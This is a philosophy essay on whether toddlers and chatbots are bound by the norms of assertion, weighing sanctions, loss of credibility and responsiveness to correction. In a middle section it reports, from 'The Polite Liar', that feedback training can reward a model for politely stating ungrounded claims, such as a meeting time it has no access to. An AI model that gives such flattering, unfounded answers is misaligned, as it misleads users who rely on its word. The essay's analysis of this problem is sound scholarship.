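# Sanctions and responsiveness to correction as tests of a norm-governed speaker, in children and chatbots

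## Assertion and the norms that bind a speaker

Assertion is the speech act of presenting something as true. A doctor who gives a diagnosis makes an assertion, and so does a stranger who remarks on the weather. Philosophers of language mostly agree that norms govern assertion, so that people may ask a speaker to back up what she says and criticise her if she has no grounds for it. They agree much less about what makes a speaker subject to these norms, and the question is hardest to settle for speakers at the edge of the practice of asserting things. A toddler says "zoo!" when asked what she did today, and a chatbot answers questions about tax and geography. Both appear to make assertions, but there is real doubt about whether the norms apply to them.

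### Words and what a speaker does with them

A speech act is something a person does in saying something. J. L. Austin, the philosopher who founded the general theory of speech acts, distinguished between uttering meaningful words, the act a speaker performs in uttering them, and the effect on the hearer. Someone who calls out "The ice over there is very thin" to a skater utters an English sentence, thereby warns him, and may frighten him. Asserting, like warning, asking and ordering, is an act of the second kind. "There is beer in the fridge" and "Is there beer in the fridge?" concern the same possible state of affairs, but only a speaker of the first vouches for it. The logician Gottlob Frege called this extra ingredient assertoric force.

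A declarative clause can lack the force of an assertion. A speaker who says that if it is raining there will be umbrella salesmen in the street leaves open whether it is raining, as Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry. A whole sentence can lack this force too, as when an actor says on stage "I'm in the biology department". He is playing a man who asserts this, and he isn't inviting anyone to draw conclusions about his own job. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne add the case of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to practise the pronunciation or test a microphone.

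G. E. Moore supplied a way to tell asserting from reciting. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. On the usual explanation, a speaker who asserts the first half implies that she believes it, and then denies the belief. The clash disappears if she says the first half without asserting it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a pupil called Robin whose teacher asks her to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out that the side gate is closed and adds that she doesn't believe it. This isn't odd, because reading aloud requires her only to say what is on the page.

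### When one may assert something

In 1996 Timothy Williamson proposed that a single rule governs assertion: one must assert *p* only if *p* has the property *C*. Theories differ over what *C* is. Williamson proposed that the speaker must know *p*. The main rival theories require instead that *p* be true, that the speaker be justified in believing *p*, or that the speaker believe *p*. Justified here means roughly that it is, or would be, reasonable for the speaker to believe *p*.

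One argument for the knowledge norm comes from lotteries. Suppose a friend holds one of a million tickets and nobody has seen the result. Telling her flatly "Your ticket did not win" sounds wrong, however good the odds, and the knowledge norm explains why, since the speaker doesn't know that the ticket lost. Supporters also note that "How do you know?" is a natural challenge to almost any claim. This argument is weak because "Are you sure?" is just as natural, and by the same reasoning it would show that people may assert only what is certain.

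Four cases from the literature, lightly adapted, separate the candidates.

| Case | Seems proper? | Knowledge norm | Truth norm | Justification norm | Belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man tells the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right | Yes | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| A woman says she has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it | Yes | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
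| A creationist teacher, going by the scientific evidence, tells her class that humans evolved | Yes | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Someone states as fact a hunch that happens to be true | No | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Permits |

Only the justification norm matches the first reaction in every row, but it less easily explains why a well-supported claim that turns out false still seems defective. Defenders of the knowledge and truth norms can reply, as Keith DeRose does, that the cat's owner breaks the norm but reasonably takes herself to be following it, and so deserves no blame. Critics find this distinction between breaking a norm and deserving blame spurious. If it holds, a speaker can break a norm of assertion without deserving criticism, which anyone who wants to tie norms to penalties must take into account.

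Experiments on whether proper assertion requires truth have had conflicting results. In 2013 John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex in her watch collection, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Participants overwhelmingly answered no, as they would if proper assertion required truth. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel then noticed that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken, and that Turri had asked what she should say rather than what she was permitted to say. When they changed both details, most participants gave the opposite answer. Markus Kneer also found that the justification norm best predicted people's judgements. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pagin and Marsili write that the later studies shift the balance of evidence against norms that require truth, though they want more research. Marsili co-wrote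 one of those studies.

The four norms differ in what it takes to apply them, which matters more here than their ranking. Applying the truth norm means checking a sentence against the world. Applying the other three also requires facts about what the speaker knows, believes, or has reason to believe. If it is unclear whether a speaker has beliefs or reasons at all, it is equally unclear how that speaker could keep or break those three norms.

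### Duties that follow an assertion

The norms so far concern what a speaker needs before she asserts something. Cepollaro, Labinaz and Marsili (2019), in *Assertion and its Social Significance*, distinguish these "upstream" constraints from the responsibilities a speaker takes on by asserting it. Williams and Bayne list four such responsibilities. Other people expect an adult speaker to defend her claim against reasonable challenges, to explain why she thinks it true, not to contradict it blatantly a moment later, and to retract it (openly withdraw it) if it proves unsupported.

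Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, adds that an assertion entitles its audience to repeat the claim and leave the duty of justifying it to the original speaker. If a colleague says that the train leaves at six, her listener may tell his sister, and when the sister asks how he knows, he can refer her to the colleague. This is much of what makes assertion useful, and it also shows why people care who or what made the claim originally.

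Philosophers describe the responsibility in two ways. For Charles Sanders Peirce and later William Alston, a speaker who asserts something is liable to blame or penalty if it is false. Brandom and John MacFarlane emphasize her obligation to meet appropriate challenges or withdraw the assertion. A speaker is *accountable* if others may properly sanction her for breaking a norm, and *answerable* if they may properly ask her to defend, explain or withdraw what she has said. In adults the two usually go together. Someone who misreports a figure in a meeting has to correct it when a colleague objects, and the others will check her numbers next time.

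Michael Rescorla goes further than most by denying that any norm governs making an assertion. He holds that norms apply only afterward, when a speaker who is challenged must defend the claim or retract it. If he is right, a speaker can breach a norm of assertion only in responding to a challenge.

### Wrong outputs and broken norms

Here are three mistakes. A thermometer reads 20 degrees when the air is at 15. A toddler points at a picture of a rhinoceros and says "dinosaur". A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra".

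The chatbot's answer comes from a large language model, a very large set of numerical parameters that a computer uses to calculate likely continuations of a text. Developers first *pretrain* the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the parameters until the model predicts the next fragment well. They then *fine-tune* it, in part on human judgements. Raters compare or score replies, developers train a second model to predict their preferences, and further training shifts the chatbot towards replies that would score highly. When someone uses the chatbot, the model works from its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account, which includes the conversation so far. A user who types "No, it's Canberra" adds those words to the context window but does not change the parameters. A new conversation begins without the correction unless a memory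 feature carries it over.

All three outputs are wrong, as anyone can show with a second thermometer, a picture book or an atlas, but it doesn't follow that anybody has broken a norm. The word "correct" tends to hide this because it has one use that carries an "ought" and, many philosophers argue, another that doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) surveys a long dispute on the point. If "green" means green, then a person who applies the word to a red object says something false. Opponents of the idea that meaning is normative hold that this only classifies her statement as false, and that one needs a further premise to conclude that she did what she ought not to have done. Their critics reply that correctness is inherently normative. The dispute about meaning remains unsettled, but the thermometer is an easier case. Its reading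 is inaccurate and its owner will recalibrate it or throw it out, but nobody supposes that it has failed in a duty.

We can therefore ask of each case whether the output can be assessed as correct or incorrect, and whether the norm binds whoever or whatever produced it. A *norm-governed speaker* is one bound by assertoric norms, as opposed to a device whose output is merely accurate or inaccurate. The thermometer's reading can be correct or incorrect, but the norm does not bind the thermometer. What the toddler and the chatbot say can also be correct or incorrect, but whether the norm binds them is disputed.

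Some doubt that a chatbot's output can be true or false. On an influential view, words mean something only if a speaker intends to communicate something by them, and there are good reasons to doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept these doubts but still hold that when a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They support this with examples of human slips. A doctor means to text his child a reminder about a test at 4pm but sends it to a nurse, who carries out a patient's test at that hour. The nurse can fairly say that she followed instructions, although the doctor did not intend to give her any, because the message kept its public meaning. By the same reasoning, "Sydney" is a false answer to a question about Australia's capital, whether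 or not the chatbot meant anything by it. It seems right to judge the answer separately from the chatbot. A user can fault the answer, and rely on an atlas instead, without deciding whether the chatbot has done wrong.

What would make the norm binding? Philosophers often compare assertion with chess, where moving two pieces of wood across a board counts as castling only if the rules of chess are in force for the player. In *Which Kind of Norm?*, a supplement to their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Pagin and Marsili explain the limits of this comparison. Chess players seldom disagree about the rules and can look them up, whereas philosophers have argued for decades about the norm of assertion. People also seem to recognise an utterance as an assertion before they hold it to any standard, which would be odd if being subject to the standard made it an assertion. A community may tacitly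 accept the norm, but that is hard to reconcile with so much disagreement. Or each speaker may have her own version, but then it is hard to see how private versions could produce a shared practice.

Another proposal is that the norm binds those who understand it. Some relevant evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who gave 12 language models Moore's odd sentence and asked whether what Robin said made sense. The models accepted the sentence far more often when Robin read the first half from her worksheet than when she asserted it, by 53 percentage points on average if they reasoned before answering and by 40 if they didn't. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the reading scene raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points. Most of the models, then, can tell asserting from reading aloud. But their written reasoning often mentioned Moore by name, and their judgements about Robin did not match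 their own ratings, in a separate task, of what she was likely to say. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Even a perfect score would not settle whether the models are bound by the norm, because someone can understand a rule without being bound by it, as when a scholar masters the traffic law of a country she has never visited. Understanding isn't necessary either, since a driver who has never read the traffic code must still stop at a red light.

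### Sanctions and correction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A sanction here is a negative response to a breach of a norm, chiefly a loss of credibility. Fine-tuning for correctness may give a chatbot's outputs the descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots still fail the sanction requirement, because losing credibility is not bad for them.

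Williams and Bayne reply by comparing chatbots to toddlers. Adults keep loose track of how far they can rely on a small child's word, but toddlers are not as sensitive to their reputation as adults are, and losing credibility is not bad for them in any robust sense. Still, a toddler can learn something when a carer says "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". Williams and Bayne suggest that chatbots, similarly, may not be sanctionable "in the full sense" in which an adult is, but that people can assess them against the norms of assertion and some "may be appropriately responsive to correction".

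Williams and Bayne make the suggestion in half a sentence and don't say what makes a response appropriate. A fuller version would presumably require the speaker to revise or withdraw a claim when there is good reason to and stand by it otherwise, since a speaker who gave way to every objection would drop true claims as readily as false ones. If a child or a chatbot manages this but loses nothing by being wrong, is it answerable for what it says, or are the people who correct it only adjusting an instrument?

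## Three conditions for sanctioning a speaker

Butlin and Viebahn would class the chatbot as an instrument. Their argument starts with what kind of practice assertion is and turns to chatbots only at the end. Its steps are roughly as follows.

1. Assertion is a social practice, and norms govern it.
2. The norms of such a practice apply to a participant only if the others can sanction that participant for breaking them.
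3. So nothing can make assertions unless the agents it deals with can sanction it.
4. They can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker.
5. Losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot, because a chatbot has no interests.
6. So chatbots cannot make assertions.

Few people in this debate dispute the first step, and the argument depends mostly on the second. The second step answers a question that the comparison with chess left open, which is what puts a norm in force for a given speaker. Other answers are that the speaker understands the norm or intentionally commits to it, but as Williams and Bayne note, these may lead back to disputes about whether chatbots understand or intend anything. Appealing to sanctions avoids some of those disputes, since it depends on how other people respond to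 a speaker and what their response does.

Kauppinen (2018), in *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability*, gives some support for the second step. He takes a norm to be a rule that someone is accountable for following. In his example, an apple can fall short of a standard, as a thermometer can, but it isn't accountable for being the right shade of red. In the standard cases, people hold each other accountable by imposing sanctions. For social norms, he goes further and makes the norm's existence depend on sanctions. If nobody in Sweden minded spitting on the floor, Sweden would have no social norm against it.

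One could accept all of this and still resist the second step, because a practice may need sanctions without needing them for every participant. Parking rules might well lapse if the police never fined anyone, yet they bind a foreign diplomat whom the police cannot fine. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that the host country can expel the diplomat, so she can still be sanctioned. Even then, their argument needs a reason to rule out exceptions.

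Brandom's picture of conversation may supply one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) says that, for Brandom, commitments and entitlements are social achievements that depend on people assessing one another, and concludes that accountability cannot pass to machines. If a speaker's standing consists in how others assess it, then a speaker that assessment cannot affect has no standing to gain or lose. But Brandom's account requires more than Butlin and Viebahn's conditions, which require users to assess the chatbot but don't require the chatbot to assess its users.

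### Outputs that are supposed to be true

Besides sanctionability, Butlin and Viebahn require an asserter's outputs to have a *descriptive function*. Their purpose must be to describe how things are, whether or not they do so correctly.

*The Function of Assertion and Social Norms* (Graham 2019) uses a version of a philosophical account of functions. On this account, a thing has the function of doing F in a system if it does F there, this benefits the system, and the thing persists there because of that benefit. For example, hearts pump blood, which keeps animals alive, which keeps hearts in existence. The thing itself need not benefit. A screwdriver can't benefit from anything, but people keep making screwdrivers because they want screws driven in.

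Graham argues that assertion has the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. He builds on a thought experiment by C. A. J. Coady about Martians whose reports on absent things are always false. Any Martian who checked the reports would soon stop relying on them. Speakers make reports largely to be believed, so they would then have little reason to continue. Coady concluded that any practice of reporting must be reliable. Graham thinks this goes too far, because the thought experiment rules out only a practice in which every report is false. He still concludes from it that hearers must get something from the practice, namely true information. If so, true assertions help explain why people still make assertions.

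A language model that has only been pretrained seems to fail this requirement. Its outputs may function merely to be probable continuations of a text. Given an essay full of errors, such a model functions well if it adds more errors. Fine-tuning can change this. When developers train a model for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, whether outside sources support a reply), they strengthen the tendencies that produce true replies, and do so because the replies are true. This fits Graham's pattern, with developers and users as part of the system that benefits. Williams and Bayne add that people use chatbots partly because the outputs are informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist.

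Fine-tuning may not work this way in practice. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), training on human feedback rewards courtesy to the user regardless of whether what the model says is true. Its example is a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar. If raters reward such a reply because it sounds helpful, its function is more plausibly to please people than to describe the world.

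This objection is weaker if raters check the calendar and mark the reply down than if they judge it by tone. Butlin and Viebahn claim only that models tuned for groundedness or correctness *may* meet the requirement, so the objection seems too strong against them. But it is a good reason not to extend their conclusion to every chatbot that developers have trained on ratings.

A thermometer also has a descriptive function, since people make thermometers to show the temperature. So requiring a descriptive function excludes pretrained models and actors' lines but not instruments, which Butlin and Viebahn need sanctions to exclude.

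### Loss of credibility as a sanction

Kauppinen distinguishes the responses to breaking different kinds of norm. People shun or ridicule someone who breaks a social norm, courts fine or imprison someone who breaks the law, and moral wrongs call for blame. He asks what the corresponding response would be when someone has only made a claim without good grounds.

Kauppinen's example, published four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, is Speculative Sam, who announces in the pub that Putin will attack with full force before the winter is over. Sam believes it, but he knows no more than anyone else at the table. When the others press him for evidence, he says only that he knows the Russian soul. Nothing important depends on the conversation, so resentment would be out of place, but his friends can trust him less. They will give less weight to the next thing he tells them, and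 may be less keen to work out a question with him. Kauppinen holds that a norm is *epistemic* (roughly, about knowledge and evidence) if and only if breaking it makes this response fitting, even when nobody doubts the speaker's honesty. He calls the response a "quasi-sanction". If Sam's friends let him see that they trust him less, he may be more careful next time.

Graham's account helps explain why the response would matter to someone like Sam. Speakers typically want to influence what other people believe, and they lose that influence over a hearer who stops believing them. Little enforcement is necessary where interests coincide. For example, a honeybee that dances to show its hive mates where the food is gains nothing by misleading its relatives. Human interests conflict much more often, and speakers are then tempted to deceive, or to pass things on without caring whether they are true.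 Graham thinks assertion stays reliable in part because people demand truthfulness from one another and enforce the demand. An online essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, says that when someone publicly asserts a proposition, the hearer wants that person to stake some reputation on it.

Loss of credibility is also easy to impose. It takes no court or committee, and the hearer has a selfish reason to impose it, since she doesn't want to be misled again.

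But this also makes lowered trust an awkward sign of accountability. People stop relying on a bathroom scale that shows three different weights within a minute, without thinking that they are penalising it. Lowering one's trust is often just a sensible response to evidence. For it to be a sanction, something else has to be true of the one who loses the trust, and Butlin and Viebahn try to specify this with their three conditions.

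### The three conditions

The first condition is that the people who deal with a speaker *keep track of its credibility*, as colleagues and neighbours do for one another. An unsigned note on a windscreen fails this condition, or comes close to failing, because the reader can disbelieve the note but can't apply her distrust to the writer's next claim. Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the condition, since users can notice how often a chatbot gets things right and whether its answers are consistent. However, a company may put a new model behind an old name, so a user who has learned to distrust a chatbot's arithmetic may be holding an earlier model's mistakes against it. This doesn't seem to stop chatbots from meeting the condition, since newspapers keep their reputations when their staff change.

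The condition is easy to meet, and the bathroom scale meets it too. One could make it stricter by requiring a particular kind of trust. Williams and Bayne mention Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller's proposal to separate mere reliance, based on a machine's track record, from "quasi-trust", based on expectations about how it *ought* to perform. A user who feels let down by a wrong answer, rather than just revising an estimate of the error rate, would be showing quasi-trust. Butlin and Viebahn evidently don't require this much, since they let a device like the scale meet the condition.

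Next, the speaker must be *sensitive to the fact that others keep track*. A witness shows this sensitivity when she chooses her words more carefully after a lawyer catches her in a mistake. A recorded "Please mind the gap" announcement doesn't, because it plays the same way however many passengers have stopped paying attention.

Here Butlin and Viebahn are more tentative about chatbots. They suggest that some might pass because they were fine-tuned on human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two of their examples are Google's LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) and DeepMind's Sparrow, both from the early 2020s. LaMDA's developers fine-tuned it on examples of "good" and "bad" exchanges, according to Noema's *The Model Is The Message*. DeepMind trained Sparrow on people's judgements of its replies.

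The first two conditions alone would let a rather simple device qualify. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people can press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Butlin and Viebahn count it as meeting both conditions, because people keep track of its accuracy and their verdicts change what it does. But they also write, in a passage that Williams and Bayne quote, that "it still seems implausible to say that the thermometer is producing assertions", or that anyone can sanction it.

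They conclude that a third condition is needed, namely that losing credibility must be *bad for the speaker*. The witness meets this condition because she wants the court to believe her, but the thermometer doesn't, since recalibration isn't bad for it.

The thermometer is a counterexample to the claim that the first two conditions are enough. It supports the third less directly, since something else might explain why the thermometer isn't an asserter. Williams and Bayne, for instance, point out that it can't defend or explain its readings. Butlin and Viebahn's proposal is attractive because it matches an ordinary idea of what a sanction is, but it needs more defence than the example provides.

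Butlin and Viebahn think LaMDA and Sparrow both fail the third condition. In a passage Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, they argue that even if people deduct credibility points from these systems and feed the result back to them, "there is no sense in which this is bad for the systems", because the systems have no interests of their own. Butlin and Viebahn don't offer a full theory of interests, but they suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings.

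A chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence on this point. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, published conversations in which he asked the chatbot LaMDA about its hopes and fears. Noema describes a good deal of "follow the leader" in those exchanges, with LaMDA's replies depending on the conversation so far.

The verdict could change with the technology. Butlin's page on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a report he co-wrote which argues that some AI systems may realistically be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future, and that systems with interests of their own are therefore no longer a distant concern. It also lists a chapter on whether AI systems have desires. One consideration there is that many of these systems learn by reinforcement, and that similar forms of learning go with desire in people and animals. If a chatbot came to want people to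 believe it, losing credibility would presumably be bad for it, and people could then sanction it according to Butlin and Viebahn's test.

Their verdicts, extended to a few neighbouring cases, come out like this.

| Case | Descriptive function? | Others can track its credibility? | Sensitive to this? | Loss of credibility bad for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermometer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
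| Self-recalibrating thermometer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model with pretraining only | No | Yes | No | No |
| LaMDA and Sparrow | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Typical adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Does training on feedback amount to sensitivity?

The "perhaps" about sensitivity deserves a closer look, because training on human feedback differs from ordinary concern for one's reputation in several ways.

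Raters mostly judge individual replies, whereas credibility belongs to speakers. When Sam's friends stop trusting him, they doubt his next claim even if it is well founded. Standard training on ratings has no such carry-over, since a false reply about geography doesn't lower the score of a true one about tax. The training makes a model sensitive to whether people like particular outputs but not, at least not directly, to how far they are prepared to take its word. If *The Polite Liar* is right that the ratings reward politeness, the connection between ratings and credibility is even weaker.

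Most raters are also not the people who later rely on the chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn require that a speaker be open to sanction by the agents *with which it interacts*, and Löhr's account of assertion suggests why this might matter. He argues that an assertion creates duties to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend to have a good reason for saying so, and it is normally the friend, not the community at large, who may demand an explanation. If a chatbot misleads a user about opening hours, she may trust it less without affecting its training.

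Löhr's own imagined case closes this gap, because the person who loses trust also provides the feedback. His "Alexa 2.0" is a household assistant that goes on learning from its owner for a year or more. When it gives the wrong time for a film, the owner's complaint helps to change the device. Still, the device is like Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer with a much better command of language. It meets the second condition if the thermometer does, and the case gives no further reason to think that it registers its owner's distrust.

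It also matters which thing is supposed to be sensitive. A paper listed on Butlin's PhilPeople page is about which of the entities associated with a language model, if any, would be a mind. The candidates it favours include the "virtual instance", roughly the model as it runs in a single conversation, and views that bring in the persona the model presents. If the speaker is the instance, the training ended before it existed, and the raters were judging its predecessors. It would be like a person who inherits a dislike of lying because liars among her distant ancestors fared badly. The dislike may make her honest, but it isn't a response to anyone's opinion of *her*. A persona that lasts through many conversations and rounds of training would be a better candidate, since people could give it low ratings and later find it changed.

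Kauppinen's definition of a sanction suggests that the second condition should require the speaker to register that others are keeping track. He defines a sanction as a response that can be expected to make people follow the norm more often when it is "made manifest to the subject". Pressing the button makes accurate readings more likely, but it is hard to see how anything could be manifest to a thermometer.

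Requiring the speaker to think explicitly "they trust me less now" would be too much, though. Graham, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, observes that people can learn to do something without being aware that they are doing it, or why. A new employee whose colleagues keep rechecking her figures may become more careful without ever having thought about her reputation. It would be more reasonable to require that the speaker pick up signs of how far its present audience trusts it, and that these signs affect how it speaks to them, whether or not it thinks about them. Being reshaped by past ratings does not meet that requirement. A chatbot might meet it within a conversation, where a user's expressions of doubt enter the context window, but this would not depend on the raters having judged its credibility, and training would matter only because it produced the ability.

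Butlin and Viebahn must mean the weaker requirement, because they say that the thermometer meets it. The second condition then requires only that people's verdicts on the outputs change the outputs. On that reading some chatbots pass, but so does any device with a suitable feedback loop, and the distinction between speakers and instruments depends almost entirely on the third condition. Strengthening the second condition would exclude the thermometer without mentioning interests. Butlin and Viebahn would then need a different example to show that a sanction must be bad for its recipient, namely a speaker that can tell when others have stopped believing it, adjusts what it says accordingly, and loses nothing.

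## Whether a sanction must be bad for the speaker

A clerk at a station information desk comes close to being such a speaker. She is in the last hour of her last shift, and tomorrow she is emigrating. She tells a traveller that the Leeds train leaves from platform 4, sees that he doesn't believe her, and turns her screen round to show him. His doubt changes what she does next, but it isn't bad for her. She has plainly asserted something, yet if we apply Butlin and Viebahn's third condition to this exchange alone, she hasn't, because he can't sanction her. Either the condition is too strong, or a loss can be bad for someone in a less obvious way.

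### Why a sanction might have to cost something

It seems that a penalty must take away something the offender has reason to keep. If a library suspends the card of a borrower who has already moved to another continent, most people would say that it failed to punish her, not that it punished her painlessly.

The condition also fits the way sanctions influence people. Someone who stands to lose by speaking carelessly has a reason to check her facts, and nobody has to alter her to give her that reason. If a speaker has nothing to lose, other people can still improve its output, but apparently only by changing whatever produces it. A sanction that doesn't matter to the speaker therefore seems to be a form of recalibration, like pressing the button on the self-recalibrating thermometer, which makes the readings more accurate without giving the thermometer any reason to be accurate.

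This argument from influence shows only that a sanction should give the speaker a reason to take care, and people have reasons that don't concern their own good. The clerk may want the traveller to catch his train. His disbelief then gives her a reason to show him the screen, even though she would be no worse off if he went to the wrong platform. Butlin and Viebahn could probably accept this. They link having interests to being conscious or caring about things, and caring whether a stranger catches a train seems to qualify. On this generous reading, losing credibility is bad for a speaker whenever it gets in the way of something she cares about.

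### Sanctions that change a standing

Brandom offers an alternative that doesn't mention the speaker's good. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he distinguishes external sanctions, which can be described without normative words, from internal sanctions, which change what the offender is entitled to do. For example, a group might punish a man for entering a hut without permission by hitting him with sticks, which is an external sanction, or by withdrawing his right to attend the next festival, which is an internal one.

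*Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019) explains why Brandom doesn't think that the blows themselves make even a beating a sanction. Brandom imagines early hominids who have no language or concepts but who beat one another for wrong moves. Any run of beatings fits indefinitely many rules. Perhaps the group beats those who enter the hut without permission, but the same blows may also have fallen on everyone who entered at dusk, or with wet feet, so you can't tell from the blows which rule is being enforced. According to Salis, a beating is a sanction because it alters the offender's standing, against a background in which members of the group treat one another's moves as appropriate or inappropriate. Pain alone isn't enough, since a falling branch can hurt just as much without being a sanction.

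That shows only that pain isn't enough for a sanction, not whether a sanction must leave someone worse off. Suppose the man in the hut hates festivals. He has lost a right, and anyone who finds him at the festival may throw him out, but he is no worse off. As with the emigrant's library card, it sounds wrong to say that he has been punished, but more or less right to say that he has been sanctioned. Ordinary usage probably won't settle the matter, so it is better to look at what Butlin and Viebahn use sanctions for, which is to explain how a norm comes to apply to a particular speaker. Withdrawing someone's rights because of what he did is a way of treating the norm as applying to him, whether or not he misses them.

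For assertion, the relevant right on Brandom's account is the right to entitle others to repeat one's claims and to refer any challenge back to oneself. Speakers in good standing have this right, and the boy who cried wolf loses it. After two false alarms, the villagers are no longer entitled to run up the hill on his word, and a villager who passes on his third warning has to answer for it herself.

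Losing that right is different from losing credibility. A traveller who disbelieves the clerk because of her accent lowers her credibility, but she is still as entitled to his belief as before. A swindler whom everybody trusts has credibility without being entitled to it. The difference matters for an objection that Salis takes from the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who argues that if being correct depends on what people are disposed to sanction, Brandom has only replaced one regularity in behaviour with another, and has lost the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. Salis defends Brandom by stressing that people can assess a move correctly or incorrectly. For example, someone can tell the traveller that he was wrong to doubt the clerk. A mere drop in trust, such as a person might have in a bathroom scale, can't be judged in this way unless somebody can ask whether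 the scale deserved it.

Some AI researchers also define sanctions without mentioning harm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines them as words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval, which includes both frowns and praise. On this theory, a behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared among strangers, encourages it or discourages its opposite. What is appropriate for a chatbot that helps to write comedy differs from what is appropriate in a kindergarten, and nobody can state many of the norms involved exactly, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. The definition is useful to developers because they can't write such norms down as rules, but can learn about them from people's approval and disapproval.

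Leibo and colleagues discuss both unidirectional and bidirectional sanctioning for future "norm-sensitive" AI. Unidirectional sanctioning requires little more than a chatbot that people can praise and rebuke. In bidirectional sanctioning, the chatbot would also express approval or disapproval of what people do, which is closer to Brandom's picture of participants who assess one another.

Their definition leaves out some cases. Someone who swears at a jammed printer expresses disapproval but conveys it to nobody, because a recipient must at least be able to take in the disapproval as a response to what it did. A chatbot that receives "No, that's wrong" in its context window and then revises the claim is a better candidate for a recipient than the printer, but the revision doesn't show that it understands the words as disapproval and not just as more information about the topic.

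### Whether a chatbot or a thermometer can lose its standing

Löhr would say that a chatbot has standing to lose. He holds that commitments and entitlements fall on the chatbot itself, because people have no other way of describing what it does in a conversation. He uses the idea of a *conversational score*, a running record of who has said what. A claim that nobody challenges becomes part of the common ground, the information that both parties may take for granted. If a household assistant has given its owner the wrong showtimes for two films, she may refuse to add the next showtime it gives her to the common ground until she has looked it up.

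However, the way people must talk about a chatbot may not show what the chatbot is. According to Löhr, people must either broaden their notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or conclude that chatbots don't really speak. He prefers the first option, but a critic could just as well choose the second.

The critic can find a reason in *Asymmetric Communication*, which accepts that an algorithm's outputs can prompt people to keep score but denies that this makes the algorithm a scorekeeper too, as mutual assessment would require. Salis likewise describes Brandom's sanctions as reciprocal, since a speaker acts with her assessors' expectations in mind and they respond to whether she meets them. A record that only the user keeps would then be like a teacher's private notes on which of her textbooks contain misprints.

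A simpler worry about the thermometer is that if any change of status counted as an internal sanction, thermometers could undergo one, and so could banknotes. When a car fails its annual inspection, nobody may drive it on the road until a garage has repaired it. This changes the car's status and what its owner may do with it, but the inspector hasn't sanctioned the car. Similarly, a hospital that withdraws a thermometer's certificate changes what nurses may do with it.

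Brandom's distinction avoids this result if we take it strictly, because an internal sanction changes what *the offender* is entitled to do. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that it has given two wrong dates and must support every further date with a source. The chatbot can no longer state a date on its own word. It can carry this extra burden of proof by supplying sources, whereas a thermometer has no way of giving evidence for a reading. This is close to the reason Williams and Bayne give for treating the two differently, and it doesn't depend on whether either has interests.

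The chatbot's compliance may be no more than obedience, since it would also have complied if the user had asked for every date in Roman numerals, which is no penalty. One test would be to let the user discover that the two dates were right all along. A speaker who understood the demand as a penalty for her errors would then have grounds to ask the user to lift it, which she would not have if she had taken it for a preference about format. A chatbot that reliably drew this distinction without a hint from the user would be treating its standing as something it could lose and regain, whether or not it minded the loss.

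### Speakers who do not care whether people believe them

People differ in how much they mind losing credibility. Imagine a woman of ninety, Edith, who tells visitors about the history of her village. She often gets dates wrong, and her neighbours stopped relying on them years ago. She knows this and doesn't mind. Still, nobody would say she has stopped making assertions. If she tells a visitor that the bridge dates from 1931, and he finds "1951" carved on the parapet, he can fairly object that she shouldn't have sounded so sure.

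Edith refutes the third condition only if "bad for the speaker" means that the speaker minds. Williams and Bayne explain the condition as requiring that the loss be against the speaker's interests, and people can have interests that they ignore. Smoking is bad for a smoker who doesn't care about his lungs. One day Edith will want a doctor to believe her about a pain in her chest, or a neighbour to come when she says that the kitchen is on fire. If people's distrust has spread from her dates to everything else she says, it will harm her, even if she doesn't care about it now.

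It is harder to say that losing credibility is bad for a man who gets the weekly sales figures wrong so often that his colleagues stop asking him for them, as he hoped they would. On balance the loss is good for him. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that it is still bad in one respect, since he may later need the same colleagues to take his word about something important. That seems fair, but this harm is small and hypothetical.

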